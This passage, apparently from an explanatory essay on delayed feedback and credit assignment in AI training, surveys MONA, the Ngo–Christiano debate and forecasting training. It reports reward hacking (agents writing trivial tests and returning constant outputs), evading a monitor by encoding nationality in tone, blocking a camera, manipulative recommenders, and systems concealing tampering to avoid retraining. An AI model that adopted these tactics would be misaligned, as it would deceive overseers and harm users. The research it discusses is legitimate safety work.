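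Comparing attempts gives no signal if they all have the same result. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *My FAULT* that 59% to 64% of the groups of attempts in their early runs on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, gave no signal for this reason.

The method has the agent examine each finished attempt and report its mistakes, giving the type of mistake, the step and an exact quotation from that step. A program checks the quotation. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each type of mistake is associated with failure, and training penalises the steps in proportion. To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, the researchers had a separate language model mark the decisive mistake in each failed attempt. A method scored 1 if it penalised that step most heavily, 1/2 if the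 step came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The new method averaged 0.494, compared with 0.303 for GiGPO, which compares attempts that pass through the same state, and 0.266 for a random order.

Zhu and colleagues' agent beat a GiGPO agent with the same starting point by 10.4 percentage points on ALFWorld, but did 2.7 points worse on a question-answering task with few steps. This suggests that finding the decisive step matters mainly when there are many steps to choose from.

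Fan and colleagues use a simpler approach, in which a general-purpose model estimates the probability that each step made progress, and this estimate is added to the step's usual credit. Success in familiar ALFWorld rooms rose from 66.3% to 90.0%, and in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, from 59.1% to 72.2%.

The first version of the scoring rule would have trained the WebShop agent to browse more and buy less. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong products, so its purchases scored low while searching and going back scored high. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training began and changed the rule to compare purchases only with other purchases. They acknowledge that the added credit can change what the agent finally learns, which RUDDER's redistribution can't do.

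In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the model also reviews an entire failed attempt. It picks at most three steps and writes a correction for each, and training changes the agent's behaviour only at those steps. On a test of multi-step tool use, the trained agent scored 41.9%, compared with 31.6% when trained with GRPO and 25.9% before training.

The study's best evidence about causes comes from a separate test, in which the team replayed failed attempts up to the chosen step, inserted the correction there and let the agent continue. This raised success by 8.7 percentage points, while giving the same correction at the start of a fresh attempt raised it by 2.7. Because the team could rerun an attempt with one thing changed, it did not have to infer causes from which mistakes usually accompany failure.

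Hidden mistakes are harder to trace to a specific step. Two language models chose exactly the same step 85% of the time when a tool had returned an error, but only 57% of the time when the mistake was in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. These figures measure only agreement between the models, which may sometimes both choose the same wrong step.

*GraphHCA* (2026) applies the hindsight ratio to such agents by comparing the chance of success before and after a step. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5, and one that lowers it to 10% has a ratio of 0.25. All of these methods need many complete attempts with known results. A developer can run thousands in a day in ALFWorld, but can't rerun a student's year with a different laptop.

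### How many people it takes to detect a late effect

When nobody can rerun the past, the alternative is to compare large groups. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users fall into serious debt within a year, and a new version raises this to 10.5%. A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group of a randomised experiment:

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate and $d$ is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With $p = 0.10$ and $d = 0.005$, each group needs $1.44/0.000025 = 57{,}600$ people, all followed for a year. Because $d$ is squared, detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would take 1.44 million people per group.

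A large AI company has enough users for this, but the experiment would show only the average effect. About 5,760 people in the old version's group and 6,048 in the new version's group would fall into debt, and the company couldn't tell which 288 were the extra cases. If the new version kept nobody out of debt, the chance that it caused any one indebted user's debt in its group would be about 5%. A jury can still decide that a product was a "substantial factor" in one person's harm, but training requires identifying which conversations to discourage.

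Good records can make the experiment much smaller. Suppose the whole effect falls on the one user in 20 who asks the assistant about money, and the new version doubles their risk from 10% to 20%. The average rise across all users is still half a percentage point. If the developer logs who asked about money in both groups, it can compare only those people. It then needs about 200 of them per group, which means enrolling about 4,000 users per group instead of 57,600. This works only if the version doesn't affect who asks, and if the developer chose to record the topic before knowing that it mattered.

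### Many systems acting on the same people

In the year before falling into debt, a person may have used several AI systems, seen thousands of adverts, changed jobs and taken advice from relatives. Even complete logs of these events would not be enough to determine how much each one contributed to the debt.

Advertising companies face a small version of this problem when a buyer has seen several adverts. Criteo AI Lab's *Criteo Attribution Modeling for Bidding Dataset* (2017) contains 16.5 million advert displays from 700 campaigns and 45,000 purchases or similar actions, about one for every 370 displays. One simple rule gives all the credit to the last advert clicked, and another splits it equally. Both credit the adverts with the whole purchase even if the person would have bought the product anyway. Applying the last-click rule to AI systems would mean blaming whichever assistant the person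 used last before the problem appeared.

Randomisation can isolate one system's effect even when many other causes act at the same time. If a coin toss decides which version of an assistant each person gets, other systems' effects fall equally on both groups on average. Different companies can run separate experiments on the same people at the same time, provided each assigns its versions independently. However, if 1,000 systems with no effect were each tested at the 5% level, about 50 would still look harmful or helpful. Harms that arise only when two systems act together are harder to find. Detecting a joint effect of half a percentage point takes four times as many people as detecting an effect of that size from one system, and 1,000 systems form almost 500,000 pairs.

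Experiments also give coarse feedback for training. A developer can use one to attribute an outcome to a version of the assistant, or to one behaviour varied on purpose, such as whether the assistant suggests seeing a doctor. Testing 100 behaviours this way is feasible, but an assistant's advice can vary in far more ways.

When the action wasn't randomised, researchers can use a causal model, which states what influences what and adjusts for common causes of the action and the outcome. The model can recover the true effect if the records include every important common cause and enough people who took each course of action. Researchers can't tell from the records whether a common cause is missing. Off-policy evaluation of the sepsis system was fragile because so few patients had received the treatment the system recommended.

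Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach the control group, as the experiments on social media feeds did. If an assistant recommends the same cheap town to thousands of house-hunters, rents there rise for everyone. The developer could instead assign whole towns to each group, but people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of just 0.01 between neighbours' outcomes, the sample needed per group rises from 57,600 people to about 633,000, or 633 towns.

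Some outcomes happen only once, such as the collapse of the northern cod. If many AI systems had advised the fishing fleet, complete logs of their advice would show which boats went where, but estimating how many fish would have survived without that advice would still require a model of the cod population.

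## Whether short feedback horizons make training safer

Even if a developer could trace late outcomes to the actions that caused them, training on those outcomes might be dangerous. A system rewarded for how things look next year can earn reward by hiding its mistakes or influencing the people who will judge it. Some AI safety researchers therefore want training to reward each action based only on what people think of it at the time, and want humans to do the long-term planning.

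### One step at a time, guided by a forecast

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into MONA, the method introduced earlier, in January 2025. The name is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each action receives the reward

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Training maximises this sum one step at a time, so rewards from later steps do not affect how the action is reinforced. A step might be one turn of a conversation or one web request.

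MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets an undeserved reward through two or more actions that only work together. Suppose an agent files a company's receipts and then writes a report, which an auditor checks against the files. If the agent leaves out an awkward receipt and writes a report to match, the audit goes perfectly. Suppose also that filing everything gets an immediate score of 1.0 and a later audit score of 0.6, while leaving out the receipt gets 0.9 and then 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the total, so the agent learns to leave out the receipt, which gets 1.9 instead of 1.6. MONA replaces the audit score with an overseer's forecast. An overseer who sees no reason why a missing receipt would help forecasts 0.6 either way. Filing everything then gets 1.6 and leaving out the receipt gets 1.5, so the agent learns to file everything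 even though the overseer never suspected a trick.

The MONA paper includes a theorem about what agents have an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the current reward, including the approval.

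The agent still gains by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well, as the chatbots in the shopping experiment did with false claims about televisions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and give flattery as an example.

### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, an agent solved simple Python problems in two steps. It read a description of the problem and wrote ten tests, then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed language model gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The score did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the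 weight of the reward for the program.

The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 reliable tests to measure the true quality of the agent's programs. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could already solve such problems. To leave room for improvement, the team told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. The researchers believe this affected what the agent tried during training, so the experiment is some way from normal practice.

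Ten agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Both groups received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also reinforced the earlier choice of tests.

Both kinds of agent at first wrote programs with obvious mistakes, and made fewer after about 300 to 400 training steps. By then their tests already differed. In one problem, the function had to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

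After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The researchers think the length penalty strengthened the cheating, because returning the list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and returned a constant.

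On average, the ordinary agents ended up with more training reward, but the MONA agents wrote better programs according to the reliable tests. Both kinds of agent had tried multi-step cheats during training, so a failure to discover them doesn't explain why the MONA agents avoided cheating.

However, the approval in this experiment did not encourage thorough tests. Ten copies of an easy test could get full marks under either method. The MONA agents probably wrote varied tests because the model already tended to, and their training did little to discourage this. Easy tests are less likely to contain mistakes, so a much longer training run might have pushed even MONA agents towards them.

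The other two environments gave similar results. In a loan-approval task, the ordinary agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor didn't notice. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this. In a small grid world, the ordinary agent learned to block a camera to collect a reward twice, while the MONA agent did the task as intended.

### Approval that depends on what happens next

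The researchers then changed how they produced the approval in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a separate model that didn't learn during training, let that model accept or reject the loan, and used the score for its decision as the approval. The agent still optimised a single step, but it cheated again by learning to write summaries whose tone led the other model to decide based on nationality.

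A one-step optimisation horizon is therefore not enough. The feedback must also not depend on events that the action can influence. Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge whether a plan seems good without looking at how it turned out. If the overseer instead let the whole task play out, observed the final reward and worked out how much each action had contributed to it, MONA would be identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

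### Recommenders that change their users

An incentive to arrange later states is a problem outside toy tasks too. For example, a recommender system that optimizes over a long enough horizon can raise its reward by making users easier to please.

Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of science posts and 30% of angry political posts. If the feed shows only angry posts for ten days, the reader develops a taste for them and clicks on 80% from then on. Over 30 days with one post a day, science posts get 15 clicks and angry posts get $10 \times 0.3 + 20 \times 0.8 = 19$. A system that optimises only the next click shows science posts, while one that optimises total clicks over any period longer than about 17 days shows angry posts.

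Carroll and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive with simulated users, whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender showed them. They penalised the recommender for moving users' preferences away from how they would have changed without it. With the penalty, the recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. The result depends on a model of how preferences change, which a real platform would have to estimate from its own users.

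Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that the incentive to change users can appear even when the learning algorithm considers only immediate results. They simulated a content recommender that learned this way, then added an outer process that adjusted the learning and kept the versions that performed best over a longer period. This process favoured versions that changed their users in ways that improved the recommender's later performance. A company could unintentionally do the same if it trains models on today's clicks but chooses between them by their results after three months.

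Short horizons are not always safer for users, as the clickbait model described earlier showed. A longer horizon helps users when harming them lowers later reward, but hurts them when the harm raises it, as with the reader who has learned to enjoy being angry.

### What short horizons cost

MONA systems can only learn strategies whose value an overseer can see in advance. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. They prove that if the approval equals the long-run value of a state under an expert's play, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it improves on the expert's choice at every step, but ordinary reinforcement learning will usually earn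 more reward than this system.

MONA protects against plans that people can't understand, but not against slow harm that neither the overseer nor the system expects. Before the heart-drug trial, a panel of cardiologists would have approved of suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and a system trained on their forecasts would have learned to recommend drugs that killed people. Judging the drugs only by their immediate effect would have led to the same recommendation.

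Developers also have to choose the size of a step. If it is too large, the agent can cheat within it, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. If it is too small, the overseer has to evaluate a huge number of minor choices. The paper recommends using the largest step that people can judge accurately, which could be very small for a highly capable system.

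The team considered the systems of early 2025 too weak to need MONA and advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it instead. It proposed MONA for much more capable systems whose cheating might be impossible to detect.

### Ngo's objections to short-horizon training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against this kind of training in 2020. His main objection was that it makes supervision much harder. A supervisor training a Go program on final results only needs to know who won, but one training it on approval needs to know how good every move is. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Seeing the results also makes ordinary work easier to judge. For example, people can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacted.

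He also showed that long-horizon training can lead to exactly the same choices as approval. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and give a long-horizon agent the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each reward subtracts the best approval available at the next step, so the later approvals cancel out. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, and the overseer gives 0.8 to thorough tests and 0.3 to trivial ones. At the second and last step, the best available approval is 0.9 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. The rewards for the first step are then $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$ and $0.3 - 1.0 = -0.7$. Once the agent adds the last step's reward, the totals are 0.8 and 0.3, the same as the approvals.

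The danger therefore comes from combining a long optimisation horizon with a reward that has mistakes in it, not from the long horizon itself. Defenders of approval accept the equivalence but point out that a developer could obtain this special reward only by collecting approvals first. Rewards for outcomes are easier to write down, but a capable long-horizon agent can search for a single outcome that the designers scored wrongly. With approval, the overseer would have to make mistakes at many steps along the way.

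Ngo's third objection is that supervision detailed enough to train a competitive system would bring manipulation back. Suppose a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its supervisor judges each paragraph by how well the finished book will sell. To do this, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the rest contains persuasive propaganda, a supervisor who predicts it in detail may be persuaded by it, but a vague prediction isn't enough to judge whether the opening is any good.

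MONA's results are some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. In the programming task, the agents learned to program even though the approval was crude. In the grid world, even with a lot of random noise added to the forecasts, there was still an optimisation horizon, somewhat longer than one step, at which the agent did the task well without cheating. But these tasks were very small, and it is much harder to forecast the value of a paragraph in a novel or of one decision in a ten-year research programme.

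### Long-term goals from short training

Training on short-term feedback might still produce a system with long-term goals. *Scheming AIs*, the 2023 report discussed earlier, considers how a system could develop goals that extend beyond the training episode even though nothing that happens after the episode affects its training.

If training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in a one-day episode, the result could be an agent that wants coins that day or one that wants coins regardless of when it gets them. Both collect as many as they can during training, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them unless the agent gets a chance to give up coins today for more next week. An agent that wanted coins regardless of timing and understood how training worked might pass up that chance, because taking it would lead the developer to retrain it.

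Human evolution is a partial analogy. It selected for reproduction, but people care about their reputations after death and about things that don't affect how many children they have. The analogy isn't close, because developers have far more control over training data than evolution has over its results. Developers can test whether an agent cares about outcomes beyond its feedback horizon by offering it later gains in exchange for early sacrifices in realistic simulations, although a system that recognised the test could pass it.

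Although their results might suggest a stronger claim, Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the training incentive to plan a multi-step cheat. It doesn't guarantee that the system won't cheat. They mention that a model might acquire a stable character during training and pursue plans that the final reward never encouraged. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people making long-term plans.

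### Whether later measurement corrects short-term training

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow kind of failure in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than actual crime, since a police force can lower reported crime by discouraging reports. As AI systems do more of society's work, Christiano expects organisations with measurable goals to outcompete the rest. Human intentions would gradually lose influence over the future, without any single disaster that would make people stop.

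Ngo replied that measurements used as training feedback must be cheap enough to repeat millions of times, while those used only to check whether a deployed system is doing a good job can each cost thousands of times as much and take years. Many more things can be measured in the second way. Whole academic fields might study the effects of a widely used AI system. If the system never trained on their findings, it would have no practice at fooling the researchers, and people could replace it if the findings were bad.

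Christiano answered that developers wouldn't keep the slower measurements separate from training. Those measurements are their best estimate of whether a system works, so they will look for training methods that do well on them. He thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also thought that a method that worked at every scale from a second to a month would probably extend to two years. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month. But a good evaluation after either one year or two years isn't what people want. He compared the situation to training on evaluations after a week, checking after a year and caring about the result after a century.

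Ngo considered long-term trial and error a weak force because it is so slow. How weak it is depends on how developers use the later results. If a company chooses the best of eight models once a year, each choice uses three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no choices. After ten years it has used 30 bits, far too few to teach a system how to deceive the evaluators, though possibly enough to favour a model that already does. If the company instead trains on 10,000 pairs of one-year results, each comparison can provide up to one bit, so the total could approach 10,000. Late measurements lose their value as an independent check much faster with this training than with yearly selection.

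The GPT-4o update gives each of them some support. OpenAI's checks before release had the same flaw as the training signal, as Christiano would predict, but the company still withdrew the model within days. Facebook took until 2020 to cut the emoji points it had introduced in 2018. Each company could correct its mistake, but how quickly it did so depended on how visible the harm was and how good its other metrics looked.

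By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Christiano disagreed mostly about generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. Ngo thought that a system trained on many kinds of instructions would most naturally learn to do what people ask. Christiano thought it could just as easily learn to do whatever people would rate highly, and that the two behaviours would look the same until the raters made a mistake. Neither had experiments that could settle this over periods of a year or more.

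### Barak, Edelman and the lengthening horizon

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman are more optimistic about short-term training in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that AI systems will have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks and a smaller one in long-term planning. Part of their evidence is that chief executives are not the people with the very highest IQs. If they are right, companies will mostly want AI systems for short tasks, and people will stay in charge of strategy. They present their claims as more likely than not, since predictions are hard.

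Christiano agreed that AI systems would be best at short, well-defined tasks and that developers could limit them to such tasks. He found the evidence about executives weak, because experience matters, companies don't always choose the best candidate, and executives are still unusually clever. But he mainly argued that developers might accidentally give systems long-term goals while trying to fix short-term cheating.

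Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software. The company could judge the code by reading it along with the system's explanation, but it would probably also run the code and check resource use and users' comments in the first hour, because this catches more mistakes. Training then rewards any code that makes the first hour look good, including code that deletes error logs. Months later the company finds the missing logs, labels those cases as bad and adds them to the training data. The system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within a few months. The company can't easily tell which has happened, and each time it repeats this process, the system has a reason to hide tampering for longer.

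In one version of his argument, 5% of systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The company catches and removes 90% of the short-term systems, which tamper carelessly, but none of the long-term ones, which wait. The share of long-term systems rises to 34% ($5/14.5$), and to 84% after another round. Developers usually adjust one model rather than select from a large population, so these percentages only illustrate the direction of the selection pressure.

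A company has good reasons to prevent this, because it loses money if its AI system destroys logs, much as it would if it employed a dishonest accountant. Climate change is harder to control because most of the damage from emissions falls on other people. Christiano expected companies to notice tampering because they would lose money from it. However, he thought retraining would quickly remove the cases they noticed, so they could keep using the system without finding out whether they had solved the underlying problem. In what he called a wild guess, he put the chance of a serious problem of this kind at 40% if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

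Farquhar and colleagues make a related comparison with antibiotics, where a weak dose leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their loan experiment supports this less directly than it appears to. The ordinary agent evaded the monitor, but it also hid nationality in the tone of the summary in a run where the team had accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. Gemini probably avoided mentioning nationality before the training began. So the agent learned to exploit an unmonitored channel, but not because of pressure from the monitor.

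### What each horizon contributes

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to follow when the optimisation horizon and the evaluation horizon are considered separately, because a developer can shorten either one alone:

| | Overseer judges the action when it happens | Later events determine the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit for this step only** | MONA. The system gains nothing by arranging later events, but training misses harm that the overseer doesn't foresee. | A bank scores each loan by whether the borrower repaid it. Training can catch late harm, but the system gains by influencing whatever the bank records. |
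| **Credit for later steps too** | Ordinary reinforcement learning with a rating for each step. The system gains by making later ratings easier to earn. | Reinforcement learning on a year of real results. Training can catch harm that builds up over many actions, and the system has the most to gain from arranging events. |

In Christiano's story about deleted logs, a company goes from training on short-term feedback to also training on penalties applied months later. Each late penalty makes the code's effects over those months matter to its reward, even if every piece of code is a separate one-step episode. Ngo prefers to keep late measurements out of training. The company would then still learn about slow harm, but training would give the system no reason to hide it.

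Training on simulated outcomes is hard to classify as either short- or long-horizon feedback. Raters see a forecast of the later outcome, so nothing the system does in the real future can change its reward. Farquhar and colleagues still regard hindsight feedback as riskier than foresight for very capable systems, and they use the loan task as their example. In that task, the model that decided the loans read the agent's summary, which gave the agent a way to steer it. By contrast, the team behind the shopping experiment recommended a simulator that didn't see the conversation, so the chatbot could influence the simulated outcome only through what the customer bought.

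### Hindsight creep

Keeping real outcomes out of training may not be enough to make it safer, because judgements made in hindsight can enter a forecast indirectly. Some researchers call this hindsight creep. For example, an advert might be so persuasive that it makes people obsessed with paperclips. Someone who foresaw this would reject the plan, but the people in that future would say everything is wonderful. If the overseer can't understand a strange future and decides to trust the people living in it, judging the plan beforehand gives the same answer as judging it afterwards.

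Reports can have the same effect. An overseer who sees predicted video of a future city can judge it by their own standards, but one who sees only a predicted satisfaction survey has to rely on the respondents' judgement, which the advert may have influenced.

MONA is vulnerable to this whenever the overseer relies on someone else's prediction of success. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well an action will turn out. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, realise that it will lead to a high score and bet accordingly. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. This is why they prefer an overseer who can see for themselves why an action would help, although the system can then learn fewer strategies. An overseer who relies on a forecast of whether users will say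 they are satisfied in a year gives up most of MONA's protection, even if training does not wait a year for the answer.

Hindsight simulation depends even more on who does the judging. In the shop, the simulated customer who had talked to the chatbot also compared the stores afterwards. This did little harm because each customer's requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, was factual and fixed in advance. But a companion chatbot could gradually persuade a lonely user that friends are more trouble than they are worth. An accurate simulation would then show the user a year later with no friends and quite content. If the user or a simulated copy of them rated that outcome, training would reinforce the persuasion. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt keeps it from biasing the forecast, but the chatbot has still changed the standards of the person who judges the outcome.

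Developers can reduce the problem by showing the judge plain facts about the outcome, such as how often the user sees other people, and by choosing a judge who hasn't talked to the chatbot. They could also record what users want before they start using the chatbot and judge the results by that. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A music teacher whose pupils come to love an instrument that didn't interest them at first would do badly by that standard. A penalty like the one in the simulated recommenders, for moving people's preferences away from the path they would have followed anyway, would also count against the teacher.

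## Proposals to judge AI systems by later results

Some researchers think the benefits of training on later results outweigh these dangers, and want AI systems to learn from what happens months after they act. Others avoid the wait by training models on past events whose outcomes are already known. The European Union instead requires companies to monitor some AI systems after release, although most of these requirements have not yet taken effect.

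### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose rewarding AI systems for measured effects instead of human ratings. They call feedback given before the effects are known "prejudgement", and object mainly that it limits what a system can discover, because raters won't reward a strategy they don't appreciate. They suggest that an agent trained on expert answers 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms.

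Under their proposal, a health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's reward might be exam results. The agent would learn from one long stream of experience instead of short episodes, so it could recommend something unpleasant now that has benefits months later. Users would state a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network would select the measurements that make up the reward and how much weight each one gets. If users later said they were unhappy, the network would change the weights on those measurements.

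The chapter reports no experiment with rewards that take months to arrive. Some of its best evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt immediately. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more through trial and error.

Health results come much more slowly. Suppose people's resting heart rates change over three months by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 beats a minute, and one piece of advice lowers them by 1 beat a minute more than another. Detecting the difference takes about 400 people per group ($16 \times 5^2 / 1^2$). A company with 8 million users could make 10,000 such comparisons every three months, which is useful but a tiny fraction of the practice AlphaProof had.

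Silver and Sutton see an advantage in this slowness, because waiting for real results, such as those of a drug trial, may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI systems improve themselves. But developers in a hurry could avoid the wait by rewarding whichever measurements change soonest. Heart rate and sleep can change within weeks, while heart disease takes decades to develop, and the heart-drug trial showed that a drug can improve an early measurement and still kill people.

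### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, accepts much of the forecast about agents learning from experience but rejects the plan for keeping them safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that agents can game measurements of the world, just as they can game human ratings. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could bribe or threaten the examiner.

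Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because a powerful agent could force the user to give good feedback. Adjusting the reward over time helps only if some version of it is safe to optimise. Byrnes imagines a system in which feedback sets the weights on 100 measurements, and argues that every combination of weights would lead a powerful agent to behave badly. He doesn't prove this, but he offers to find the loophole in any reward function that someone writes down. That is a reasonable challenge to people proposing such agents, but it leaves open whether a safe reward function exists, and Byrnes thinks one probably does.

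His examples require an agent far more capable than a fitness app. He expects patching to keep working until agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and conceal their behavior to avoid it. Weaker systems could game the same measurements in simpler ways. For example, an AI fitness coach could remind people to wear their trackers more often, which would raise the recorded steps without any extra walking.

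For slow harms, a bigger weakness is that the plan relies on people noticing a problem. Silver and Sutton describe an agent that makes too many paperclips and whose reward changes when people show concern. In the French loneliness trial, people enjoyed their chatbot conversations while becoming lonelier, so their feedback would not have led the system to change.

Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Like MONA, this approach would reduce the incentive for elaborate schemes but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

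### Training on questions that history has answered

Developers can sometimes train on outcomes without waiting for them, because a model's knowledge stops where its training data ends. If the data ends in June 2025, it doesn't include the result of a September 2025 election. A developer working in 2026 can ask the model who will win, show it only news from before the vote, and score the answer immediately.

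The score has to reward honest probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, one of 50% scores 0.25 and one of 100% scores 0.30. The model therefore does best by reporting what it believes.

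In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions, and its forecasts were at least as accurate as those of much stronger models such as OpenAI's o1. They estimated from a simulation that betting on its forecasts would have returned over 10%. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), similar training improved a larger model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen.

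Prediction markets supply few forecasting questions, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had language models write them from about 248,000 news articles. They kept about 52,000 of the 745,000 questions generated. One was about who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. After training on these questions, a model with 8 billion parameters became competitive with much larger ones.

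Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained an agent that looks for its own evidence. It searches a dated archive of news, reads articles and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It does this on several dates before the event, so one event provides several lessons. The team started with GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, trained it on 1,028 later events, and tested it on events from March to May 2026. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors over all the options, so they can go as high as 2:

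| Forecaster | Correct top answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Most of the gain came from setting better probabilities. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. The articles the trained model found improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. The trained model still forecast worse than the betting crowd. On a geometric average, it gave the true outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

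Small details of training can make a model's probabilities less accurate. GRPO normally divides the rewards in each group of attempts by their spread. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model's forecasts are around 80% and vary by about 5 points. The attempts' scores differ by about 0.02 if the event happens and about 0.08 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread gives the two outcomes weights of $0.8/0.02 = 40$ and $0.2/0.08 = 2.5$, so training pulls the forecast towards $40/42.5$, or 94%. Ye and colleagues left out the division, and when they put it back as a test, the model became overconfident, although its top answer was correct about as often.

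Better forecasting could make foresight feedback more accurate, since a rater could use a trained model to predict the likely results of a piece of advice. But the evidence so far covers short periods. Training on several dates helped most for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, and the training period lasted seven months.

### How the answers leak

This method works only if the model can't find out the answer in advance. The simplest way it could do so is by remembering the answer from its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data extends into 2024 may remember what happened. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore later information doesn't work, because language models can't reliably tell when they learned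 something.

The date a developer gives for the end of a model's knowledge is also only approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose stated knowledge ended in October 2023. The model answered that there was no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by using only events that happened after the model's public release.

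Search engines can leak the answer too. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 questions with known answers and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. One search about North Korean missile tests returned a database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated through 2023.

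The team then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had found a page giving the answer. With clean pages it had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.11. The effect on an average question would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with a complete leak.

Even the wording of a question can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues describe a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model can infer from being graded on the question in 2025 that she didn't. In Chandak and colleagues' data, more than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained their own answers. A model trained on questions with these leaks left in became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints.

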